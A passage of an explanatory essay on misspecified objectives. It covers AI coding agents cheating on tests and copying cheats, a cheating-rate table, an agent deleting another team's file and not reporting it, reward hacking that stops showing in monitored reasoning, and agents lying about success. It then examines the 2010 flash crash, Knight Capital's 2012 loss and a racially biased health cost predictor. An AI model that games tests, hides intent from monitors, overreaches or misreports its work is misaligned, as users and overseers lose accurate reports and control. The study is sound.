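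Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, however, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

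In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. This is another way for harm to grow during a delay, because agents that start later see more cheating. But on a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

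Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Its knowledge of the rule worked as an error signal even when the record indicated that cheating would pass. That may not hold in other settings. Vaid mentions a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's experiments also used only programming problems, each with one faulty test, and in most of them the first cheat was planted.

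### Rates in December 2026

The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. The tracker covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's page with others that Faisal reports.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
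| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

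Faisal describes a test case much like the router, in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The request measured success by the amount of space freed, so deleting a large file that was in use counted as better than deleting a small one that wasn't. The missing report made things worse, because the other team would learn of the loss only when it next needed the file.

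Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking, but it is also a side effect in the sense of Amodei and colleagues, since the agent did free the space. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) collects cases in which coding agents complete a task but cause damage along the way. In one, a script wipes the earlier entries from a log. In another, an agent makes files open to every user of the computer because it was asked to ensure that teammates had no access problems. About half of the cases involve deleting or overwriting something, but the benchmark consists of the 150 top-ranked candidates, so this share doesn't measure how often agents do harm.

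### Better aims or better guesses about graders

Some of these rates have fallen quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5 on the same scenarios. Comparisons across tests are much less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 12.6 percent at AISI and GPT-6.2 Sol's was 1.1 percent at Gray Swan, but the two tests used different tasks and definitions of cheating, so these rates don't establish an elevenfold improvement.

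A fall could mean that newer models are more inclined to do what users want, or that they have become better at predicting what graders reward and punish. In the made-up example above, a developer who penalises every cheat the monitor catches removes the reward for obvious cheating but not for subtle cheating. METR warned in 2025 that this kind of fix could hide the problem. Vaid cites an OpenAI experiment in which researchers based part of a model's reward on a monitor of its reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention to cheat.

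Measurements of whether models realise they are being tested are similarly ambiguous. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning that it might be in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo noted that the newer model might be less aware of being tested or might just show it less. The newer model also reasoned about grading criteria more often than its predecessor at the same level of effort. These results don't establish Forkast's conclusion that the model has learned to keep its awareness to itself, because a model can think a lot about how its work will be graded without hiding anything.

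The two explanations lead to different predictions. If models have better aims, their rates of cheating should stay low when tasks get harder and when the grader cannot see the cheat. If they have only become better at predicting graders, the rates should stay low mainly where the grading resembles that used in their training. Thaman's harder tasks and the study of o3 by OpenAI and Apollo Research both give some support to the second explanation, though for older models. Claude Opus 5.5's reports of the faulty test favour the first explanation, because cheating would have passed. This isn't decisive, because a developer might have rewarded this kind of report.

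Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes memorisation an unlikely cause of the low rates. The rates could still reflect a general skill at recognising what graders look for. They are therefore good evidence about tasks like those in the tests, but weaker evidence about harms that no grader has checked for, such as the loss of another team's file.

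### Reports from ordinary use

Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined how well 19 studies supported claims about dangerous properties of AI agents. They rated reward hacking "weakly plausible" based on two of the studies. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of reward hacking. Both studies found the behaviour, but it was rare, and neither confirmed that it arises under natural conditions. None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use. The assessment covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the models in Gray Swan's table.

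User complaints come from real use but have other weaknesses. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents, mostly from software developers' bug reports and online forums. The project rates 3.4 percent (121 reports) as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Another 17.1 percent describe damage that was hard to repair, and 40.7 percent describe no real damage.

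The 3.4 percent is a share of complaints, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were. People post when something has annoyed or alarmed them, so the collection omits trivial successes and harms that nobody noticed. The project did not verify the incidents, and a language model sorted them into categories. Despite the project's name, only 217 reports (6.0 percent) are labelled as reward hacking. Far more describe agents doing more than the user asked (43.4 percent) or destroying something (17.2 percent), and one report can have several labels. The collection is useful as a list of things that can go wrong, but not for estimating how often they do.

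Sampling ordinary sessions avoids the problem of self-selection. Rogero describes one such study, in which the research group Transluce searched transcripts of real programming sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce found high rates of both and rated nearly 2 percent of the transcripts as severe. An agent that overstates its success can hide the harm it causes, because its report may be the only place where the user would have learned of it.

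Confirmed harm to outsiders is rarer in these sources, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

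## Official investigations of two trading failures

Harm to outsiders is easier to document in financial markets, where exchanges record every trade and regulators can question the firms involved. American regulators investigated two failures of automated trading in detail. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a selling program followed its user's settings while prices collapsed. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because its software had a sensible goal but no working check for whether that goal had been met.

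### Nine percent of the volume

American share prices were already falling on 6 May, as investors worried about European government debt. That afternoon, a mutual fund company decided to protect its portfolio by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so its seller gains when share prices fall.

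In autumn 2010, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report on that year's flash crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces its summary. A company that press reports identified as Waddell & Reed had used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent as many contracts as were traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The company said it had not intentionally disrupted the market.

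The target had a reasonable basis. Heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers, so a seller who keeps to a small share of the volume shouldn't move the price much. Volume was a proxy for *liquidity*, the ease with which a market absorbs an order. But volume includes trades between people who buy a contract only to sell it again seconds later. If such traders pass contracts among themselves until volume rises from 100,000 to 200,000 a minute, the program's target rises from 9,000 to 18,000, even though no new buyer has arrived.

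The program's own sales could start this process. Suppose other investors trade V contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k more times within the same minute. Then:

sales this minute = 0.09 × (V + (1 + k) × sales last minute)

With V at 100,000, sales settle at about 9,900 a minute if k is 0 and about 19,600 if k is 5. If k is above about 10.1, sales keep growing, because each minute's sales generate enough volume to make the next minute's sales larger. This is a simplified model, and nobody has measured k for that afternoon, but the regulators' staffs described the same kind of feedback.

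High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding large positions, probably bought many of the first contracts. They accumulated about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. In the same few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the price fell about 3 percent in four minutes. Then, in 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, and ended up holding only about 200 more, while the price dropped another 1.7 percent.

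In the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, SEC official Gregg Berman (2010) described how the SEC and CFTC had reconstructed the afternoon of the crash. He said that standing orders to buy E-minis had fallen from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 at the low point. But the number of orders close to the current price had stayed stable for most of the afternoon, so a trader who watched only those orders would have had little warning.

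The same company had sold at least as many contracts once in the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. On 6 May the whole order took about 20 minutes. This is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, with the same seller and a similar order but a different objective. It is far from perfect, since traders were also much more nervous on 6 May.

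The falling price was an unregistered harm, in the sense used for the delivery router. It did not directly change the program's target, but the panic it caused increased trading volume, which raised the target. The program could only adjust its own sales to match one number and did not search for clever strategies, so the damage did not depend on strong optimisation pressure.

### Five seconds without trades

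At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade, automatically stopped trading for five seconds. The mechanism, called stop logic, guards against cascades of *stop-loss orders*, which many investors place as instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the exchange's software pauses trading if a cascade of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, then a little over half a percent. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

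According to a speech by CME Group, which runs the exchange, the market reopened slightly higher and rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes. The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the remaining 40,000 or so by about 2:51, mostly while prices were rising. Its selling alone was therefore not enough to make prices fall. The effect on prices depended on whether there were buyers for the contracts, which the program did not measure.

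Stop logic is a runtime check in the sense used earlier. It worked without information about who was selling or why, and without any change to the selling program. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) notes that stop logic had already paused E-mini trading several times during the financial crisis of autumn 2008.

Other automatic pauses made things worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far. These systems stopped at about 2:45, and some firms then stayed out of the market. Those firms told Berman's colleagues that they did not know whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. Each pause protected the firm that had set it, but together the pauses removed the buyers that everyone else depended on.

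Some orders to sell at any price then met only *stub quotes*, placeholder quotes at unrealistic prices that firms post to satisfy a duty to quote at all times. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and returned to $39.51 by 2:50. Procter & Gamble shares were down 23 percent at one point. Berman found it telling that buyers across the whole market could not put together about $25 million to buy the shares at that discount before they fell further.

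More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those securities' prices at 2:40. Many came from ordinary investors' orders. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed, but they let trades with smaller price differences stand, so an investor who had sold at half price had to accept the loss.

### Disputes about the cause

The E-mini crash lasted under five minutes, but the SEC needed about three months to collect the share-trading data for its analysis. Several people then challenged the staffs' account.

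CME Group (2010) replied at once that the order was legitimate and too small to blame for the fall in prices. The order made up 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and more than half of it was executed while prices were rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but the regulators did not dispute that much of the selling came after prices had reached their lowest point.

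The reply's weakness is that it compares the order with total volume, which includes all the contracts that traders were passing back and forth. The staffs also measured net buying and selling by investors who meant to keep their positions. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers in this group sold over 80,000 contracts, while the buyers bought only about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. If everyone else had behaved the same way without it, the group's purchases would have slightly exceeded its sales.

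The program's share of trading could fall below 5 percent when volume was rising, even if it was meeting its target of 9 percent of the previous minute's volume. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, 9 percent of the first minute's volume would be only 4.5 percent of the second's. Some of the program's orders may also have gone unfilled, since about half of them set a minimum price.

Berman also replied that the order affected prices partly by changing what other traders did, and that this effect took several minutes to spread through the market. The program's individual sales therefore need not have coincided with the sharpest falls.

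The order's size alone leaves most of the 2010 crash unexplained. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) used data on about 400,000 orders for individual shares to estimate how far an order of a given size should move a market. For the 2010 order, their formula predicts a fall of 0.61 percent, but the actual fall was 5.12 percent. They suggest that unusually fast selling caused the larger fall. The formula ignores speed, so the gap is consistent with that explanation, but a fragile market that day could also have produced it.

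Another popular explanation was that high-frequency trading programs had malfunctioned. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with records that linked each E-mini trade to the accounts involved, covering the day of the crash and the three days before it. They compared changes in high-frequency traders' holdings with changes in price, second by second, and found no significant change in the pattern while prices were falling. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. Slower intermediaries did change their behaviour, and never held more than 1,500. An order for 75,000 contracts was far larger than either group was willing to hold.

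This finding makes the episode more worrying, because programs following their usual routines were enough to amplify the fall. But the finding is only partly independent of the official account, since the regulators relied on an early version of the same analysis. Kirilenko and colleagues also caution that their comparison of holdings and prices does not establish the direction of causation.

Another paper, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, suggests why buyers were so scarce. Traders normally keep prices in related markets in line by buying futures when they are cheap and selling the equivalent shares elsewhere. If this activity breaks down, someone selling in one market has to rely on the buyers in that market alone. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as suggestive and say that such a breakdown can be extremely costly for the seller. Fragmented markets may therefore explain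 why the order did so much damage, but its target was still a poor one.

In 2015 American prosecutors named a different culprit, the London trader Navinder Sarao, and accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing large orders with no intention of trading, to mislead other people about supply and demand. He pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud in November 2016, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2016). The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he received a year of home detention after helping the government identify other market cheats.

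The guilty plea establishes that Sarao deceived other traders, but not that he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined E-mini orders as well as completed trades, to the millisecond. They found that the fake orders were far from the current price, and that imbalances between buy and sell orders at that distance had almost no relationship with later prices. They concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the staffs' explanation fitted the data. They could not rule out that some program had reacted to his orders, because nobody outside the trading firms knows what those programs did.

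Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the five-second pause alone caused the recovery. Reports of share trades had been arriving later and later as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. The labels may have reassured traders, though Aldrich and colleagues call this idea "preliminary and tenuous".

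Despite these challenges, the evidence still strongly supports the finding that a program sold very quickly, without taking price into account, into a market that was running out of buyers. The evidence that the program caused the crash by itself is much weaker. Even on the day the report was released, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

### A counter that stopped counting

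Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. For an order of 1,000 shares, it might send out ten orders of 100. It had to keep count of the shares already bought or sold so that it would stop once the customer's order was filled.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nearly a decade. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the code that counted completed shares to an earlier point in the program. This left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete, but Knight did not test whether the function still worked, and nobody noticed the fault.

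In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. But a technician did not copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work.

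When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag switched on Power Peg. That server had no working counter, so it kept sending small orders however many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million executions covering 397 million shares. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. It eventually lost over $460 million.

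In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 percent. As a result, some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

The SEC's account has an advantage over the report on the flash crash because investigators could trace the fault through one company's code without having to infer the motives of thousands of traders. However, the account comes from a settlement in which Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2013) press release.

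### Warnings that controlled nothing

Another part of Knight's order-handling system registered that the customers' orders were complete. This information would have stopped the router, SMARS, but nothing passed it on.

Knight also had warnings before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". A separate batch of orders triggered the e-mails, but the underlying cause was the same botched installation. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them in the hour and a half before trading began, or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

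Once trading started, the unwanted shares piled up in a holding account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. If the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions had built up at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but it mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the growth came from. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate.

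None of this changed what the router did next, so none of it was an error signal. A person had to notice the e-mails and the account, work out what they meant and find the right switch, while the router completed another 1,500 trades every second.

Knight's technicians made the damage worse when they intervened. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held the old Power Peg code, so the flag now activated it there too. The staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they looked for the cause while the router kept trading, although they could have disconnected it without knowing the cause.

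A hard limit on positions could have contained the loss even if nobody had understood the fault. At the average rate at which unwanted positions built up, a $100 million cap would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million. Reaching the cap would probably have taken longer, since only one server was malfunctioning at first, but the loss at that point would have been similar. Knight had the technology to impose such a limit, since one of its trading groups already used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies.

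### Different repairs

In both failures, software traded too much too quickly. The selling program correctly carried out a misspecified objective, whereas Knight's router had a sound objective but broken feedback. The table compares how five checks would have worked in each case.

| Check | Selling program, 2010 | Knight's router, 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate count of completed trades | Already worked, and the program stopped at 75,000 | Would have stopped each order once it was complete |
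| Limit on price | Could have slowed or stopped sales as the price fell | Knight had one, but it didn't cover these orders |
| Comparison of orders received with orders sent | Would have found nothing wrong | Would have found the fault almost at once |
| Cap on the firm's total position | Probably no help, since the firm wanted the whole position | Would have stopped the router if the cap was low enough |
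| Pause by the exchange when prices move sharply | Probably stopped the fall in E-minis | Might never have triggered in stocks that moved gradually |

The SEC singled out Knight's lack of a check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. Such a check works only because a customer's order reliably records what the customer wants. The selling program's instructions also recorded what its user had asked for, but they left out what the user would have wanted if prices collapsed.

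### Circuit breakers and the market access rule

During the flash crash, a pause helped calm one market, but uncoordinated pauses disrupted another. The existing *circuit breakers*, rules for halting the whole stock market, did not trigger on 6 May, even though the main indices fell 9 to 10 percent below their opening level. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share price moved 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes on every American exchange, so orders could not move to an exchange where trading continued with fewer buyers.

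By October the circuit breakers had triggered in about a dozen stocks. Berman called the trial successful but favoured a refinement known as *limit-up/limit-down*, which blocks trades outside a band of prices and lets trading continue inside it. This would make stub quotes harmless, since no trade could take place at a penny. He conceded that it would treat the symptom but not necessarily the cause.

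A check of this kind also misses slow price movements. A share that falls 10 percent at a steady pace over 45 minutes loses only a little over 1 percent in any five-minute period, so a breaker set at 10 percent in five minutes never triggers. A lower threshold would catch slower movements, but it would also halt trading when the price was changing for good reasons.

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have the wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

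The rule was meant to prevent errors like Knight's millions of duplicate orders, and it had applied to the firm for over a year before August 2012. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it, but they had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that he didn't notice.

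Knight had also had an earlier failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to quote prices in the live market. The error cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards to that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised Knight for making changes that would only prevent the same problem from recurring.

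Knight was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule. The case is evidence that legally requiring a runtime check does not guarantee that the check works. It provides little evidence about how often the rule has prevented a disaster, because when a broker blocks an order, there is no incident for regulators to investigate.

Sudden crashes also continued. Kirilenko and colleagues cite violent price swings in the US government bond market on 15 October 2014, which the circuit breakers for individual shares did not cover. They suggest that such events may be a normal feature of automated markets. Even so, trading systems are relatively easy to protect, because prices and positions are available within a fraction of a second and a machine can compare them with limits.

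## Audits of prediction systems trained on the wrong target

Nobody can look up how much help a patient needs in the way that a trading firm looks up its positions. A system that predicts need has to learn from a label that stands in for it, and developers measure the system's error against that label. The full error has two parts:

need − prediction = (need − label) + (label − prediction)

Training and ordinary accuracy tests deal only with the second part, so that part can be zero while the predictor is still badly wrong about need.

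### Two patients with the same illness

Suppose a hospital has two places in an extra nursing support programme and gives them to the patients with the highest predicted medical costs. Ana and Ben have the same four chronic conditions, and each needs $12,000 of care next year. Ana will get all of it, but Ben will get only $8,000 because he lives far from the clinic and can't take time off work. Carl is healthier than both.

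| Patient | Chronic conditions | Care needed | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Prediction error | Gets a place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 4 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 0 | Yes |
| Ben | 4 | $12,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | 0 | No |
| Carl | 3 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 | 0 | Yes |

The predictor makes no errors, yet Ben loses his place to Carl. Ben went without care, which lowered his recorded cost and made him look healthier than he is. A cruder predictor that used only the number of conditions would have predicted $10,000 for both Ana and Ben, the average for patients with four. It would have been off by $2,000 for each, but would have given them the two places.

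### Illness at equal risk scores

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found this problem in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for such programmes. The industry estimated that tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. Outsiders can rarely examine these tools because they are proprietary, but the researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, along with the patients' later health records.

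The study covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all of them insured. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, although the two groups should have been about equally ill if the score measured need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs showed that, at equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier studies to calculate that the difference in diabetes severity implied a 30 percent difference in mortality,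 but they did not measure deaths directly.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. It was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, competing demands from work and children, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Black patients also had lower costs from surgery and specialists, and higher costs from emergency visits and dialysis.

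Comparing average spending would not have revealed this, because Black patients in the sample were sicker and so cost more than White patients overall ($8,442 against $7,540).

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This increase measures the disparity, but it is probably larger than a better predictor could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted.

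### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors on the hospital's data. They left out race and used the same method each time, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each predictor placed in the top 3 percent.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
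| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Only the label differed, so this is strong evidence that it caused much of the disparity. All three predictors also performed reasonably well on each other's labels, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to worry about which label to use.

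Doctors' reviews could have worked as a runtime check, because doctors had information that the score did not include, but the reviews had little effect on the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2 percent, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random from each band of risk scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each band would have raised it to 26.9 percent. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected enrolment, so doctors were not solely responsible for the result.

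After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the model's inputs and training process the same. In a test on existing records, this reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. According to the paper, the manufacturer hoped to release the improved version later.

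Predicting cost made some sense because the programme was partly meant to save money, and patients with the highest future costs could plausibly benefit most. If saving money had been the only aim, much of the apparent misspecification would have disappeared. But the algorithm's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, and Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce costs overall. Avoidable cost would therefore have been a better label even for a hospital trying to save money.

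The same prediction target can suit one use and not another. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) notes that predicted spending can reasonably help an insurer set prices but may be a poor way to choose who gets extra care. Even when used to set payments, past spending may perpetuate old inequalities. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes two algorithms designed to produce fairer spending targets for Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for older people.

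### Putting the trade-off into the training

A predictor trained on the right label can still give the wrong weight to its mistakes. Missing pneumonia on a chest X-ray can be fatal, while a false alarm is usually an inconvenience. Engineers often try to correct this by changing the *loss function*, the penalty that training reduces, so that missed cases count more.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that training a model to minimise the loss used to judge it can backfire. They trained two versions of an image classifier on chest X-rays. For the first, they used a loss function that gave pneumonia 99 times the weight of any other class. They trained the second without these weights, then applied them by adjusting its predicted probabilities. They judged both versions by the weighted loss. They did the same for three other chest conditions, and for two classes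 in standard image collections, using a different type of model. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Class given extra weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss | Improvement in final classifications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.0% |
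| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower average loss in every case. For every class except lung infiltration, the worst run with this method beat the best run with weighted training. The effect on final classifications was smaller, because many changes in probability are too small to alter them.

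Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things that a loss function rewards: learning to tell cases apart, and choosing an answer given what the model has learned. If the true chance of pneumonia is q, the best prediction under the weighted loss is:

prediction = 99q ÷ (99q + 1 − q)

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of X-ray, one with a 10 percent chance of pneumonia and the other with a 90 percent chance. A model that can't tell them apart predicts 50 percent for both under ordinary training and 99 percent under weighted training. If it learns the difference, its weighted predictions only move to 92 and 99.9 percent. With weights that average one, this lowers the weighted loss by about 0.017, roughly a twentieth of the 0.368 reduction in the ordinary loss. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't help, because engineers would have to reduce the size of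 each training step to compensate.

The human trade-off still has to be included at some stage, and weighted training did much better than ordinary training with no adjustment. The explanation is less certain than the result, because comparing losses doesn't separate poor learning from poorly calibrated predictions. Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training might work well where the early stages of learning are very easy, and they tested only classification tasks.

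Adjusting predictions afterwards works for pneumonia because the model has learned the probability that the doctor needs. It would not fix the cost predictor in the earlier example, because Carl would still rank above Ben even if the hospital multiplied every predicted cost by 99.

### The limits of an audit

An audit like the one by Obermeyer and colleagues requires a second, independent measure of need to compare with the label. Their audit exposed the problem by comparing the model's scores with such a measure, group by group, which is a fairly conventional test. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional tests of validity would have approved cost as a measure and cleared the model, but that is true of tests that only check how well the model predicts spending.

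The second measure may have the same faults as the label. A count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that poor access to care leads to underdiagnosis. If Ben had never seen a doctor about one of his four conditions, an audit would count three, and he would look no sicker than Carl. The true gap could be larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured. The overview also describes arrest records as a biased measure of crime, because police make more arrests in poorer neighbourhoods.

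*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for predicting homelessness in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its label is the use of homelessness services, which leaves out people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas. The model's developers chose a 12-month label period so that it would always include a winter, when more people use shelters. They warn that the same approach would miss more people in a warmer climate.

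The 2019 audit also did not measure what happened to the patients who were passed over. Nor did it test health systems' assumption that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from extra care. Some very sick patients might gain less than moderately sick ones. The rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent describes who would be offered help, and converting it into a number of hospital stays or deaths would require further evidence.

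One audit also cannot establish how common the problem is. Obermeyer and colleagues note that an actuarial review of the ten most widely used algorithms judged all of them by how accurately they predicted cost. Similar disparities are therefore likely elsewhere, but confirming them would require access to each system and to patients' health records. Screening may at least become easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a tool called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three labels in the table above from a sample of 1,024 patients, although the tool still depends on someone having recorded a better label.

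### Health-risk scoring since 2019

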